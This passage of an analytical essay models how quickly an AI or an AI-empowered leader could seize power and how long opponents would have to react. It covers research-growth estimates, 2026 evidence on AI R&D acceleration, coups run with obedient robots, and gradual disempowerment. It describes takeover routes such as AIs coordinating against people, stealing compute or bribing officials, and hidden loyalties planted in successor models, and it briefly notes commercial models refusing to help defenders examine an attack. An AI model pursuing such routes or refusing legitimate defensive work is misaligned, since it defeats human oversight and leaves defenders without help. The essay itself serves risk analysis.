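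Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doubts they would be enough. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people often start fighting as soon as they see a chance to win together. If AIs did the same, the visible part of their rise would be as short as a coup, however long they had been gathering strength.

### Factories, money and calendars

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets ten times more efficient each year and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI does as much research as people do, it could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

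MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra thinking has diminishing returns. They assume that 100 times the effort speeds up research only about 30 times, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In an alternative model, which they credit to Phil Trammell, researchers run out of work they can do in parallel, so ten million times the effort speeds up progress only about 13 times, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century's progress in a decade is more likely than not, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials lagged.

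Building weapons would be one of the slower parts of an AI's rise. A new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, and the fastest example MacAskill and Moorhouse give, a Tesla factory in Shanghai, took ten months. In their worked example, automated factories that build more factories double in number about every two and a half years, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could later become much faster. An AI might avoid the wait by hacking existing weapons, but that would work only against armies that had automated them. Holding territory also takes soldiers or robots. Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies to take one city, and an AI without robots would need human allies too.

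Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect slow change for a different reason. They argue that new capabilities take decades to spread through the economy because companies, laws and working habits change slowly. Recent revenue growth is evidence of faster adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But customers can pay for a chatbot without letting it run critical systems such as power stations, and the revenue belongs to the companies. An AI seeking power would have to steal money, earn it through human helpers or persuade its owners to spend theirs.

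Legal and electoral calendars would slow an AI's opponents more than the AI itself, which would not need to win elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The same problem would affect laws. Research effort that grows 25-fold a year would grow 125-fold in the 18 months before most of the proposed SAFE AI Act took effect.

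### Putting AI's growth into the formula

Unless stated otherwise, the table uses the figures from the example at the start: a first signal at 1% of the strength needed, a point of no return at 50%, and nine months to understand and act. Its growth rates come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Assumption | Opposition window | Usable window |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort grows 25-fold a year | 14.6 months | 5.6 months |
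| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 29.2 months | 20.2 months |
| 25-fold, and nobody can stop the rise beyond 10% | 8.6 months | None |
| 25-fold, and the first signal comes at 0.1% | 23.2 months | 14.2 months |
| 25-fold, and opponents take three years to understand the threat | 14.6 months | None |
| Strength grows only as fast as automated factories | 14 years | 13.2 years |

The 5-fold rate is MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative estimate for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

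The time opponents have depends most on what counts as strength. If an AI can win by thinking alone, they have little more than a year. If it also needs its own factories, they have more than eleven times as long. Even opponents who took three years to recognise the threat, about as long as the Qing took, would then have ten years left.

People's slowness to react matters most when growth is fast. Alexander illustrates this with a Mars colony that starts with 100 people, doubles every twenty years and can support ten billion. If the colonists don't worry until they reach 75% of the limit, 523 years will have passed and only eight will remain. (Alexander gives 458 years and six, but the conclusion is the same.) At 25-fold growth a year, going from 75% to the limit would take about a month.

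All these calculations treat opponents as standing still. If they also have AI, what matters is how fast the riser gains on them:

**relative growth = riser's growth per year ÷ opponents' growth per year**

If the riser's research effort grows 25-fold a year and its opponents' grows 5-fold, the riser's effort relative to theirs grows only 5-fold a year. This lengthens the opposition window from 15 months to 29. If both grow at the same rate, the riser never catches up by growth alone.

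This is a strong argument for giving defenders good AI early, but it depends on their AI staying on their side. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between AIs would not help if they all coordinated against people. Defenders also have to be able to use the AI they have. For example, the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to examine the attack.

The growth rates describe AI research as a whole, not one system seeking power. A single AI could grow faster by stealing computing power, or not at all if its owners confined it.

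### The pace of AI research in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). That is about 100 years of non-stop work for one agent. This is strong evidence that copies of an AI can divide up very hard research, but much weaker evidence about taking power, because a proof requires no laboratory, factory or human permission, and a computer can check it.

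OpenAI's agents are less reliable at ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished, without help, the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

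If each attempt at a two-to-four-hour task were independent, an agent would finish three in a row only about 10% of the time. In research, an agent that fails can try again. An AI seeking power might not get a second try, because a failed attempt to rent servers or bribe an official could expose it. These success rates are therefore a better guide to how soon AI could speed up research than to how soon it could carry out a long secret plan. But they roughly doubled in seven months, so they may not stay low.

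The most detailed outside evidence comes from a small METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the central figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

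If the 25-fold growth in research effort also happened twice as fast, research effort would double every 1.3 months instead of every 2.6. Even this seemingly modest speed-up would shrink the opposition window to a little over seven months, less than the nine that opponents need. METR measured test scores, not research effort, so this is only an illustration.

Writing code faster speeds up research by less than one might expect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. One argument in the discussion of a post by Kwa, who works at METR, is that other work limits the benefit. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. That fits METR's estimate fairly well, though Kwa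 notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

Google DeepMind's statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress seem contradictory. In October 2026 it said that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

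Both statements could be true. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that research effort grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, but technology advanced at a roughly constant rate because new ideas became harder to find. AI may likewise be contributing a great deal at Google just to keep progress steady. The October report is better evidence about speed, because it used a measured index of capability, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

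Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation and accepts that bottlenecks might appear. Google's steady index is one reason for doubt. Anthropic says full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

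Experts may not recognize an AI's rise quickly enough to keep up with this pace, and an early warning is of little use if they need months to agree on whether it has been triggered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, a view it published almost four months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

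Developers could give people more time to stop an AI's rise by slowing down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had just described how it was using AI to speed up its own research.

### Leaders who already have power

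Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a president or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize much more power, even in an established democracy. They would already have money, staff and legal authority, and would not need to spend years building a party as Lenin and Hitler did.

Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse or, like many of Yoon's soldiers in South Korea, hold back. A ruler with robots in place of soldiers would not depend on anyone's willingness to obey. He could also replace the people who had helped him, so he might consolidate power much faster than Hitler, who took eighteen months.

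Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone planning it at first. During a crisis with a rival country, an army buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to give them orders. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some robots obey it.

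In this story, the first warning sign is the demand for personal obedience, which officials could notice well before any coup. Opponents run out of time when one person commands enough machines to defeat or hold off everyone else. That might not take a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Opponents would therefore do best to act while the government is still buying the systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup.

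Opponents would have much less warning if the loyalty were secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI workers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into the generation after that. An army might eventually buy systems with this loyalty. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. The secret could last longer than Aum's because no human employee would need to know it.

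All this requires AI far more capable than today's, and armies have good reasons to be careful with fully autonomous weapons. The report acknowledges that a leader might also remove the safeguards on the way to power. Even so, a short opposition window is easiest to believe in this case. Coups were quick long before AI, and this kind would not require an AI with its own ambitions, or new factories if the army already had the machines.

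### A long window that nobody uses

People could also lose control over decades, without any AI or leader planning to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, people lose much of their influence, even if each step makes someone richer or improves a service.

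*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one such path, in which capable AI spreads widely, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need. Stopping this early is difficult because most people want capable AI. The paper's historical parallel is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares before the market rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The crash was sudden, but traders had spent years handing decisions to the algorithms.

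Suppose AI makes 1% of a country's important decisions, and the share doubles every five years. It would take 28 years to reach 50%, long enough for seven four-year terms of government. But no single year would stand out as the time to act. Opponents could fail to notice the rise until it was too late to stop it, because there might never be a seizure of power to warn people about.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue, however, that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to overrule it and the means to replace it. They lose influence permanently only when they have no realistic way to restore it. By this standard, a country that used AI for nearly everything could still be safe if it could manage without AI.

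Standard Oil's opponents also had decades to act, and they eventually got the company broken up. The judges who ordered the breakup could do their work without the company's help. If courts, tax offices and newspapers could no longer work without the AI systems they were supposed to restrain, they would have to rebuild their own abilities before they could act. An office that had dismissed everyone who could do its work might need years to train replacements.
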